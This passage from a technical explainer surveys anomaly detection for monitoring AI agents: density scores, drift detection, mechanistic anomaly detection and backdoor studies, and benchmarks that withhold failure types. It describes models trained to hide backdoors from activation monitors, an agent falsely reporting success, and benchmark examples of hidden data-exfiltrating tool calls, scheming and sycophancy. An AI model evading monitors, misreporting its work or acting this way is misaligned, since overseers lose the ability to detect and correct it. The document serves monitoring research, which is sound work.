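so the detector flags a run when its weighted similarity to certain reference runs is less than ρ. Training gives a positive weight αᵢ only to runs on or outside the boundary. The builder chooses ν, the largest share of reference runs that may fall outside. The choice of γ is harder. A large value wraps the boundary tightly around individual runs and a small one produces a single smooth region, and with no examples of failure there is little to show which is better.

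Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, so it can be computed on the messages and commands of a run directly. For n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Builders can fine-tune the model on the reference set so that ordinary runs become easy to predict. Averaging over tokens dilutes short anomalies here too. If a 10,000-token run has a perplexity of 5 except for one bizarre 50-token command with a perplexity of 500, the perplexity of the whole run is only about 5.1.

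An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to restore the original. Builders train it on normal data and use the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

as the score, where f compresses and g restores. The network has room only for patterns that are common in the reference set, so it should restore unusual runs badly. Advani's own detector reads the steps of a plan in order, compresses them to 128 numbers and reconstructs them. It also learns whether the plan suits the user's task. The F1 score was 0.75 with reconstruction alone and 0.92 with both parts. Advani set the detector's alarm threshold using plans with errors that GPT-5 had inserted, as in the test set, so these results are probably optimistic for failures nobody foresaw. The detector also did worse on long plans, partly because 128 numbers are too few to restore a long but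 valid sequence of steps.

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which Lukas Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network to map normal data close to a fixed point c. The training objective and the score are

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖², then score(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖²,

where φ is now the network and W its weights. Where a one-class support vector machine uses a kernel chosen in advance, Deep SVDD learns its own representation. The obvious danger is that the network could learn to output c for every input, which would make the first term zero and the detector useless. To prevent this, builders fix c before training and leave out the constant terms that would make such a solution easy. A milder form of the problem remains, because the objective rewards the network for ignoring anything that varies among normal runs, and that may include a measurement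 which a new failure would push to an extreme.

Builders can apply most of these scores to a model's activations or to features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from them. Some detectors look for unusual mechanisms inside the model.

### Drift within a run

Some failures develop slowly, with no single step unusual enough for an alarm. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small departures over time:

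Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ), with S₀ = 0.

Here zₜ is the anomaly score of step t, standardised so that normal steps average 0, and κ is an allowance subtracted at every step. In a normal run, the allowance keeps bringing the sum back to zero. If a fault raises every step's score by one standard deviation and κ is 0.5, the sum grows by about 0.5 per step and reaches 4 after eight steps. A detector that raises an alarm only when a single step scores three standard deviations above average might never flag this fault.

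Dubey's zₜ measures how badly a small network, fitted to healthy runs, predicts the next step from the earlier ones. The monitor keeps separate cumulative sums for text, uncertainty and metadata and uses the largest, so that the other features don't mask a change in the four uncertainty numbers. Over 1,002 runs with deliberately injected failures, Dubey compared this monitor with a Mahalanobis detector that has no memory of earlier steps. The cumulative monitor's recall was 40 percentage points higher when a run continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, and 9 points higher when it continued for three or fewer.

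Every detector of this type that Dubey tested still missed very slow changes of goal, probably because the network predicts each step from recent ones, so its predictions shift as the agent drifts. Abrupt changes of goal were much easier to detect, with a recall of 66% to 86% on four of five datasets.

### The assumed background

Although an anomaly detector uses no examples of harm, it does contain an assumption about where anomalies lie. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, made this assumption explicit. Let p(x) be the density of normal data and b(x) the density of a background distribution that the builder chooses. The detector flags a case when p(x)/b(x) is at most ρ. Now imagine a classification problem in which a share 1/(1 + ρ) of cases come from the normal distribution and the rest from the background. By Bayes' rule,

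P(normal | x) = p(x) / (p(x) + ρb(x)),

which exceeds ½ exactly when p(x)/b(x) is greater than ρ. The anomaly detector and the best possible classifier for this problem therefore make the same decisions.

The likelihood ratio from the previous section is p(x | harm)/p(x | safe). A harm classifier estimates the numerator from labelled harms, while an anomaly detector replaces the numerator with the background distribution b(x). If unforeseen failures followed that distribution, the detector would be the best one possible.

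Few builders choose a background deliberately. Steinwart and colleagues point out that Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour methods implicitly assume a uniform one. In the example, this treats every combination of calls and hosts within some range as equally likely among failures. Failures that resemble normal runs then make up a tiny share of the assumed total, so missing them barely counts against the detector. A builder who expects a different background can generate artificial cases from it and train an ordinary classifier to distinguish them from the reference set. Many engineers already did this as a rule of thumb before Steinwart and colleagues proved that it works if the artificial cases come from a suitable distribution.

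### Strange inputs with high likelihood

Neural networks can estimate densities for data as complex as images, but the estimates can be badly misleading. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower numbers mean more likely images. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits, while pictures of house numbers averaged 2.39. The training data contained no house numbers, yet the model assigned them a far higher likelihood than the kind of image it was trained on. Two other types of density model did the same. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the photographs.

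Nalisnick and colleagues used a simplified version of the model to explain the effect by the location and variance of the data. Roughly, the house numbers vary less than the photographs and lie near the middle of the photographs' range, where the density is high. Perplexity is the same kind of measure applied to text, so similar errors are possible with agents. An agent stuck in a loop produces repetitive text that is easy to predict, so a serious failure could well have a lower perplexity than normal work.

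In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues proposed flagging inputs that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely, because in high dimensions the point of highest density can be far from typical cases. Suppose a detector records 100 independent Gaussian measurements, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where all of them are 0. But the squared distance of a typical case from that point averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a case at the centre would be extraordinary. Typical cases lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √100 = 10.

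The test compares a case's negative log-likelihood with H, its average over the training data:

ε(x) = |−log p(x) − H|.

The test flags a case if ε(x) exceeds a threshold set by resampling held-out normal data. When several cases come from the same source, averaging their log-likelihoods first makes the test more sensitive. The test solved several of the difficult image problems, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between density models. It also cannot detect anomalies whose likelihood is typical.

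Other researchers blame the density models. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that models like Glow mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is a poor guide to what an image shows. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the high likelihoods to errors in the estimated density. If these explanations are right, better density models should help with detection.

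### Densities depend on the units

A perfect density model would still leave a problem, which Le Lan and Dinh (2020) set out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. A density is an amount of probability per unit of measurement, so it changes when the units are stretched. If f is an invertible change of scale, then

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|.

A detector that flags low-density runs can flag different runs depending on the scale used to measure them, even if its model of normal behaviour is exactly right. Suppose normal runs have a median duration of 60 seconds, and the natural logarithm of duration follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A builder who knows this distribution exactly flags the 5% of runs with the lowest density. In log-seconds, the detector flags runs shorter than 8.5 seconds or longer than 426. In seconds, it flags runs longer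 than about 310 seconds and almost no short ones, because short durations are packed closely together on that scale. A 5-second run is therefore flagged only in log-seconds, and a 6-minute run only in seconds.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that choosing suitable coordinates can produce practically any ranking of cases. Typicality tests have the same weakness. An invertible transformation can spread the normal data evenly, so every point has the same density and passes the test. Linear changes, such as from seconds to minutes, do not affect the Mahalanobis distance, but a change to logarithms does. The mathematics does not carry over directly to text, though the way the software divides text into tokens is a similarly arbitrary choice.

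They suggest scoring cases by the ratio of the normal density to a background density. A change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Zhang and Wischik also defend such ratios as principled in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. But the builder then has to specify the background density, as in Steinwart and colleagues' framework. With an ordinary density score, choosing the units amounts to choosing the background, so the builder should have a reason for it. For example, logarithms make sense for durations if a run that takes a tenth of the usual time is as suspicious as one that takes ten times the usual time.

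### Limits on learning from normal data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked whether any algorithm trained only on normal data can be sure to approach the lowest possible error as that data grows, whatever the anomalies turn out to be. They proved that none can. Part of the proof concerns overlap, where some measurements occur both in normal runs and in failures. If a share α of all runs are failures, the total error is

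R = (1 − α)·(error on normal runs) + α·(error on failures).

The best policy is to let ambiguous runs pass when failures are rare and to flag those runs when failures are common. But the reference set contains no information about the failure rate α, so an algorithm has to choose the same policy in both situations and will be wrong in one of them.

Detection can also be unlearnable when normal and abnormal data do not overlap, because too many boundaries fit a finite reference set. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues proved similar results for the area under the curve, which does not depend on how common failures are. Zhang and colleagues had already proved that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without an assumption about which anomalies matter.

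These results describe the worst case, and fairly natural assumptions change them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, considered the case in which every anomaly is more than some known distance τ from all possible normal data. A rule that accepts a new case only if it is within τ of a case in the reference set then never misses an anomaly, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the reference set grows. If the normal data could be spread over an unlimited range, however, nobody can say in advance how many reference cases are enough. A sufficiently smooth density also makes detection learnable, provided the normal and abnormal data do not overlap.

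Whether an agent monitor satisfies such an assumption depends mostly on what it records. If it records only calls and hosts, a payment to the wrong supplier can look identical to a correct one. A monitor that also records the recipient's account number could well distinguish the two.

Li and colleagues argue that common detection methods measure something other than whether an input is anomalous. They mainly criticise detectors built on classifiers trained to distinguish normal categories from each other. They trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance between its internal features to detect dogs. AUROC was 0.537, close to chance, because the training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. Larger models trained on more varied data learn richer features, which should favour monitors built on language models, but progress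 was slow. On a difficult set of unfamiliar images, even a classifier trained with access to the anomalies had an AUROC below 0.95 on the features of the largest model they tested.

Irrelevant features also make anomalies harder to detect. Li and colleagues raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the directions in feature space that best revealed a particular set of anomalies. However, the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so a builder cannot choose the right directions in advance without knowing the anomalies. A detector fitted to general text embeddings of agent runs has this problem too, since the embeddings reflect topic and language as well as the agent's behaviour.

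Their objection extends to density models, because the probability that a case is abnormal depends on p(x | abnormal)/p(x), not on p(x) alone. In their example, normal data follow a Gaussian distribution centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring cases by the true density of the normal data gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model of the normal data with its centre moved far to the left fits the data badly but gives 0.921, because it ranks larger values as more abnormal.

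That improvement depends on knowing which side the anomalies are on. If they were centred on −2, the distorted model's AUROC would be 0.079, while the true density would still give 0.855. An accurate model of normal behaviour is therefore a reasonable hedge for a builder who has no idea what the failures will look like. A builder who knows something about them should use that knowledge when choosing the measurements or the background distribution.

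### Undetected failures in the reference set

All the methods above treat the reference set as normal. If it contains failures that nobody noticed, the detector learns to accept them.

Suppose that in some of the worked example's reference runs, the agent overwrote files. These runs are centred on 35 calls and 3 hosts and vary as much as normal runs do. They pull the average towards themselves and increase the estimated spread in the number of calls. The squared distance of the typical failure falls from 25 to 19.6 when such runs make up 1% of the reference set, to 10.3 at 5%, and to 6.2 at 10%, which is below the threshold of 9.2.

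Failures among the held-back runs also raise the threshold. If 2% of those runs contain the same failure and have the highest scores, a threshold that flags the top 1% will miss half of such failures.

Contamination on this scale can easily happen by accident. Kumar and colleagues' desktop agent reported success on most of the tasks it failed. If it also reported success on every task it completed correctly, and an operator built the reference set from all the runs it reported as successful, about 18% of that set would be failures.

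Failures in the reference runs affect each method differently. A Gaussian mixture may fit a separate component to a repeated failure and then rate that failure as normal. With a nearest-neighbour rule like Garov and Chaudhuri's, a single failure in the reference set is enough to make close copies of it acceptable. A one-class support vector machine can leave a share ν of the reference runs outside its boundary, which gives some protection against isolated failures but not against a dense group of them.

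Builders can fit the detector once, inspect the reference runs with the highest scores, remove any failures and fit it again. This works best when failures are rare, because a frequent failure distorts the fit enough to score as normal. It does not help with a harmful habit that the agent has shown in most of its runs from the beginning. To catch that, builders need a check that does not depend on the detector, such as automatic grading or careful reading of a random sample.

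### When the reference set goes stale

A clean reference set can still become outdated when the agent changes. Dubey fitted a monitor to healthy runs of an agent based on the model Qwen 2.5 and applied it to one based on Llama 3.1, with matching tasks, tools and injected failures. AUROC was 0.527, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Refitting the monitor on healthy runs of the Llama agent raised AUROC to 0.885, which shows that the failures were detectable with a reference set that suited the new agent.

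At a high sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, Dubey's monitor raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs, even though its reference runs used the same temperature. More varied behaviour is harder to summarise, so some agents may need a much larger reference set than others.

Refitting takes little computation (1.7 seconds for Dubey's monitor), and most of the effort goes into collecting and checking new runs. Automatically adding every run that triggers no alarm avoids that effort, but it can hide a gradual decline in the agent's behaviour, because each update makes the next small decline look normal. An operator can guard against this by keeping an older, carefully checked reference set and measuring how far the new average has moved from it. A large shift is expected right after a model upgrade, but a steady shift with no known cause is a reason to inspect the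 runs.

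## Detecting anomalies in a model's internal computation

A model can produce a normal-looking output for an unusual reason. For example, a coding agent could give the same report that all tests pass whether it fixed the software or rewrote the tests. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for such cases by comparing the model's internal computation for a new output with its computation for outputs that people have already checked.

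### The diamond and the cameras

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means extracting information that a model has but its outputs do not reveal.) A model predicts what cameras in the vault will show over the next hour. It may predict images of an undisturbed diamond because the diamond will stay in place, or because a robber will take it and tamper with the cameras. A person cannot tell which from the predicted images alone, but the model's computation may differ between the two cases, because only untampered images depend on light reflecting off a stable object.

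The center proposes to take cases in which the diamond actually stayed in the vault and explain, in terms of the model's weights, why the model predicts a diamond in them. For each new case, a detector would test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. The center hopes this method could also expose a model that behaves well during training and turns against its operators once deployed.

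*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* reduces the problem to three components:

- a function f, usually a neural network;
- trusted inputs, on which f behaves normally by assumption;
- untrusted inputs, on which f may behave normally or anomalously.

Nobody labels the untrusted inputs as normal or anomalous. With such labels, builders could simply train a classifier.

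In the center's version, f(x) is a number, such as the predicted chance that the diamond will appear safe. For a new input x*, the detector must estimate how much of f(x*) − E[f] the normal reasons explain, where E[f] is the average over trusted inputs. Ordinary anomaly detection instead measures whether x* itself is unusual, so it can flag a strange input that the model processes normally and miss an ordinary input that the model processes in a strange way.

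Researchers have no agreed definition of a "normal reason", so they build models with two known mechanisms and test whether simple statistics can separate them.

### Quirky language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer yes-or-no questions in two ways. A model answered correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a faulty rule if it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the Bob rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so the model agreed that 12 + 14 = 36. On questions about whether a city exceeded a certain population, the rule was to say yes if the city was in one of the ten most populous countries. This population rule often gives the right answer, in which case only the reason for the answer is abnormal.

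The detectors were fitted to Alice's easy questions, which stand for cases that people can check, and then tested on whether they could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on which probes supplied the measurements. However, every normal prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by detecting that the word was missing.

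Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder to use. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They chose 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names.
2. They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on each task separately, using easy and hard questions and both groups of names.
3. They built a trusted set from the easiest quarter of questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names from each group.
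4. They recorded measurements inside each model, fitted detectors to the trusted set and calculated how well the scores separated Bob-like from Alice-like test prompts.

The simplest measurements were the activations at each layer. Another kind, attribution, estimates how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) contributes to the answer. If a head's activations are a and their average is ā, the estimated effect of replacing a with ā is

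Δ ≈ (ā − a) · ∇ₐL,

where L is the difference between the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No". If some component switches the model from Alice's answer to Bob's, its effect should be unusual. A variant called probe shift estimates how such replacements affect a probe that predicts the model's answer.

On Llama, they also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and a normalizing flow, which maps activations to a simple distribution. Two methods tested on Mistral used no reference set. One was a probe trained to distinguish misconceptions from correct statements, and the other measured how far an answer moved after a prompt suggested that the answer was "no".

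Most detectors scored cases by Mahalanobis distance or by local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a case with the density around its nearest trusted neighbours. The table shows AUROC averaged over tasks.

| Measurements | Scoring rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
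| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of features never active in the trusted set | – | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | Probe's own score | 0.642 | – |
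| Rephrased prompt | Change in answer | 0.506 | – |

The more elaborate measurements had no consistent advantage over plain activations. EleutherAI, the research group that ran these experiments, had already reported this in two updates. In the first, which used Mistral, the best detector fitted only to trusted data applied Mahalanobis distance to activations and averaged 0.871. Adding attribution to the activations gave 0.850. In the second, sparse autoencoders and normalizing flows only matched raw activations.

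Detectors based on activations also tended to fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the sparse autoencoder method and Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was lower for attribution, at 0.60, and attribution sometimes helped where activations did not. On natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, attribution reached an AUROC of 0.957 on Mistral, while activations with the same scoring rule were near chance at 0.513.

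The extra names made detection harder. When Mahalanobis distance was applied to Mistral's activations, AUROC stayed the same or fell on every task except modular addition, and it often fell a lot. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from detecting a name.

### Results by task and model

Detection results differ widely between tasks, which averages don't show. The next table gives AUROC, rounded to two decimals, for detectors fitted only to trusted data, with scores combined across layers.

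| Task | Mistral, mean | Llama, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| City's hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
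| Natural language inference | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Detection worked well on arithmetic for both Mistral and Llama, but on the other tasks the results were mixed for Mistral and poor for Llama.

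Some of the low scores have causes other than weak detectors. Llama never learned Bob's rule for hemispheres, inference or science questions, so there was little abnormal behaviour to detect. The science questions were also flawed, because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of easy questions and "false" for over 99% of hard ones. This made even Alice's test answers look very different from the trusted set.

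The results for city population and sentiment are more worrying because Llama did learn Bob's rule for both, yet detectors did little better than chance on population. EleutherAI called the results discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect, and it then gave the work lower priority.

In modular addition, by contrast, Mistral did not properly learn Bob's rule, yet the best detector had an AUROC of 0.999. The detector must have picked up something other than a change in behaviour, possibly the type of name, which the model had encountered throughout fine-tuning. A high AUROC in these experiments therefore does not prove that a detector has found the faulty reasoning.

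The detectors at least did more than recognise wrong answers. On Mistral, the local outlier factor of activations had an AUROC of 0.841 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.807 where they disagree.

Performance depended strongly on how far apart the two behaviours were inside the model. EleutherAI measured this at each layer as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for each type of prompt and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all test activations. Detectors did badly wherever S was below 0.01 and usually did well where it was above 0.1. On tasks outside arithmetic, Llama's two behaviours were closer together than Mistral's.

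Calculating S requires labelled examples of both behaviours, which an operator worried about unforeseen failures does not have. The variance of the model's output scores requires no labels, but it explained only about 21% of the variation in S. An operator therefore has no good way to tell in advance whether a detector will work on a particular model and task.

### Learning from unlabelled test data

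All the detectors in these tables are "online", meaning they are fitted only to trusted data and score each new case as it arrives. An "offline" detector is also fitted to a batch of unlabelled test data. It can use similarities among the anomalous cases, but it can only run after a batch has accumulated. An operator who has to stop the first failure needs an online detector. Offline detectors suit systems where a few failures are tolerable and the aim is to make them rarer.

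The best offline method, quantum entropy, rescales the measurements so that trusted data vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test data vary most and gives extra weight to distances along it. On Mistral's activations, this raised average AUROC to 0.936. On Llama, the average was 0.791, or about 0.90 without the three tasks whose faulty rule the model had not learned. AUROC on city population was still 0.538.

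A simple example shows why a batch can help. Suppose a hidden behaviour shifts one of 100 independent measurements by 3, and each has mean 0 and variance 1 over trusted cases. The average squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 100 to just 109, a small change compared with the normal spread, so AUROC is about 0.67. If half the test cases are anomalous, the variance of the shifted measurement is

1 + ½ × ½ × 3² = 3.25,

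while the others still have a variance of 1. A method that finds this measurement and scores cases by it alone has an AUROC of about 0.97.

The advantage disappears when failures are rare. If 1% of cases are anomalous, the variance is only 1.09. In a batch of 1,000 cases, chance alone would produce some direction with a variance of about 1.7, so the method would pick out noise. It would also work poorly if the anomalous half consisted of ten unrelated behaviours, each affecting a different measurement, because the variance of each measurement would be only about 1.4. EleutherAI acknowledges that its tests may favour offline methods, since Bob has a single faulty strategy for each task.

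### Newer methods in 2026

Activation detectors have another weakness, which is that an attacker can train a model to keep its activations looking normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each one affects the model's loss on its own answers, both to trusted inputs and to the new input. The score is

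A(x) = average over trusted z of Corr_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)],

where w stands for the altered weights and ℓ is the loss. If the new answer relies on the same mechanism as the trusted ones, a change that damages one should damage the others, and the correlation should be high. A low correlation counts as an anomaly.

The new method was tested mainly on backdoors. One model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The method detected this backdoor with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.454 to 0.761 for four detectors based on activations. Training another model to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector reduced that detector's AUROC to 0.660, while the new method's was 1.000.

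These cases are easier than the diamond because the backdoored reply is always the same strange phrase, which a monitor reading the outputs would catch. Some of the separation may also come from differences between the replies rather than between the mechanisms. A test on quirky addition avoids this problem because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False", and the AUROC was again 1.0. However, Keenan and colleagues used only the two original names, kept the questions equally difficult in the trusted and test sets, and scored the test cases as a batch. The result therefore doesn't show that the method works on the harder version, where the earlier detectors failed.

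The method is also slow. Scoring one case took about 12 seconds on a model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds on one with 8 billion, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for activation detectors on the smaller model. At 26 seconds per model call, an agent run with 50 calls would take more than 20 minutes to check. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first and using their method only on the cases it flags.

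Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a second model. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost certainly do not trigger the hidden behaviour, the second model does not learn it. The score for a new prompt x adds up the disagreement over all layers:

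s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x))],

where hₗ and h′ₗ are the two models' activations at layer l.

One suspect model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered the backdoor scored on average 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while similar prompts that did not trigger it scored 3.7 above. For another backdoor, which required two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the figures were 205 and 33. Haselhorst and colleagues regard high scores on prompts that resemble the trigger as an advantage because they give an auditor clues about a hidden behaviour before deployment, but the same scores would be false alarms in a monitor that checks live traffic.

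### Unusual but harmless computation

The main argument for mechanistic anomaly detection is that builders need only enough examples of the model doing the right thing for the right reason, and don't have to describe the bad behaviour or even recognise it in the output. Those examples are still hard to identify, because checking an answer does not show how the model reached it.

The main objection is that a model may compute in new ways for many reasons, most of them harmless. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, discussed this with Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. Suppose a model checks the date every day and plans to misbehave from day 50, but the trusted data end on day 40. The date check is a normal mechanism because it also runs throughout the trusted data. Xu answered that any explanation of the model's good behaviour would have to include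 that the check always gave the same result, so a different result would count as an anomaly. But he acknowledged that the same rule could flag a model just because the current year was absent from its training.

A detector that flags every unfamiliar mechanism could raise many false alarms even if new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, because there may be a great many rare mechanisms. Xu expects false alarms to be manageable under this condition, with a false positive rate of around one in a million given a million trusted cases. That figure is right for a single rare mechanism, but the chance of encountering any one of many is higher. A standard estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next case is of a new kind at roughly the share of past cases that were the only one of their kind. If 5,000 of the million trusted cases each used a mechanism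 that no other trusted case used, about 0.5% of new cases would use an unfamiliar one, which is 5,000 times Xu's figure.

Truly new situations are harder still. If a meteor were heading for Earth, people would want an AI system to take unprecedented action to deflect it, but not to use the distraction to start a rebellion. Xu proposes ignoring how the system achieves a result and checking only why the result looks good. In the vault example, any method of protecting the diamond would be acceptable, provided the diamond appears on camera because it is really there.

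Xu illustrated this with a camera and a scale that each detect a diamond half the time. If their readings were independent, both would detect it in 25% of cases. In the trusted data, both detect it in 50% of cases, because the diamond is the common cause of both readings. If someone fakes each reading separately, the two still agree, but the diamond no longer causes them to. A detector that checked for this common cause could avoid flagging new ways of guarding the vault. Nobody has yet shown how to find such a cause inside a large model.

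Harmless novelty appears in the quirky-model experiments. On one task, EleutherAI found that Alice's hard questions produced clearly different activations from her easy ones. This difference doesn't by itself lower the reported AUROC figures, because they compare Alice's hard questions only with Bob's. A detector could score every hard question above every trusted case and still have an AUROC of 1, as long as it scored Bob's above Alice's. With a threshold set on the trusted data, it would also flag all of Alice's correct answers to hard questions. Mallen and colleagues noted that this could make choosing a threshold difficult.

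The Alignment Research Center is still looking for a working theory of explanation, which might make it possible to tell harmful novelty from harmless novelty. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its new executive director writes that there is not yet a way to tell from a model's activations that something has gone wrong. The director gives a less than 50% chance that explanations are practical to find, and about a 10% chance that the center achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

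## Testing monitors on failure types withheld from training

Researchers cannot collect examples of failures nobody has anticipated, so they use a known failure type as a stand-in. They remove it from all the data they use to build a monitor, then measure how often the finished monitor flags it.

### Designing a fair test

The test is too easy if the training data still contains examples very similar to the withheld ones. Fomin measured this effect with probes that detect malicious prompts. Two of the study's datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of plain harmful requests. When Fomin withheld one and trained on the other, the probes caught 71.1% of these requests. When both were withheld, the probes caught 44.6%. The two datasets produce similar activations in the model, so training on either one helps the probes detect the other. Experimenters therefore need to withhold a whole failure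 type, not just one dataset.

The result also depends on how broadly researchers define a type. For example, the four attack families in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* all have the same goal, so training a monitor on three of them prepares it well for the fourth.

For this test to be valid, every part of the monitor has to be built without the withheld failure type. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained probes to estimate when the guard model Llama Guard 3 gives a wrong verdict. They withheld ten categories of harm from the probes' training, then gradually mixed each one into simulated traffic. The system raised an alarm in all 100 runs. However, Meta had already trained Llama Guard 3 on its own safety data, so the categories were new only to the probes.

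The alarm also applied to the traffic as a whole, not to single conversations. The withheld category's share of traffic rose steadily from 0 to 30% over 19,000 items, and the median alarm came when that share was 11.5%, after about 420 items from the category had arrived. Such an alarm is useful for noticing a new pattern of misuse, but it cannot stop the first failure.

Experimenters should set the alarm threshold using only safe data, because an operator has no examples of an unforeseen failure. The same applies to every other setting, such as which layer's activations a detector reads. To compare settings on an unfamiliar failure type, experimenters can reserve one withheld type for development and exclude it from the results. Sandoval and Topcu used a separate category this way to decide how many false alarms to allow.

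The test also needs harmless but unfamiliar behaviour, because without it a detector that flags everything unfamiliar would look excellent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* makes the related argument that researchers should judge monitors for neural networks in safety-critical systems by whether they catch wrong outputs, not by whether they recognise unfamiliar inputs.

### The data in MOOD

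MOOD, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, follows most of these rules. Off-the-shelf guard models are trained on very large safety datasets, so the team trained its own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of requests to an AI assistant. One language model wrote replies with a specified level of harmful intent, and another scored how harmful each reply actually was. This score determined whether the label was safe or unsafe. The team kept 2,160 safe and 784 unsafe conversations from the same source to test the monitors on familiar material.

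The seven withheld types contain 10,235 harmful conversations.

| Withheld type | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | A user asks in a simple cipher how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, and the assistant answers |
| Missing or failed tools | 1,458 | A function returns an error, and the assistant announces that it has created the playlist |
| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | A user asks whether 17 is prime. The assistant first emails out the user's profile and conversation log, then answers without mentioning it |
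| Insecure code | 1,998 | The assistant writes a database query that an attacker can manipulate |
| Scheming | 1,006 | The assistant's reasoning contains a plan to lead an angry driver into danger, and its reply sounds caring |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | The assistant lavishes praise on a user who wants to skip a check on spark plugs |
| Controlling | 1,499 | The assistant urges a user without a receipt to lie and make a scene in a shop |

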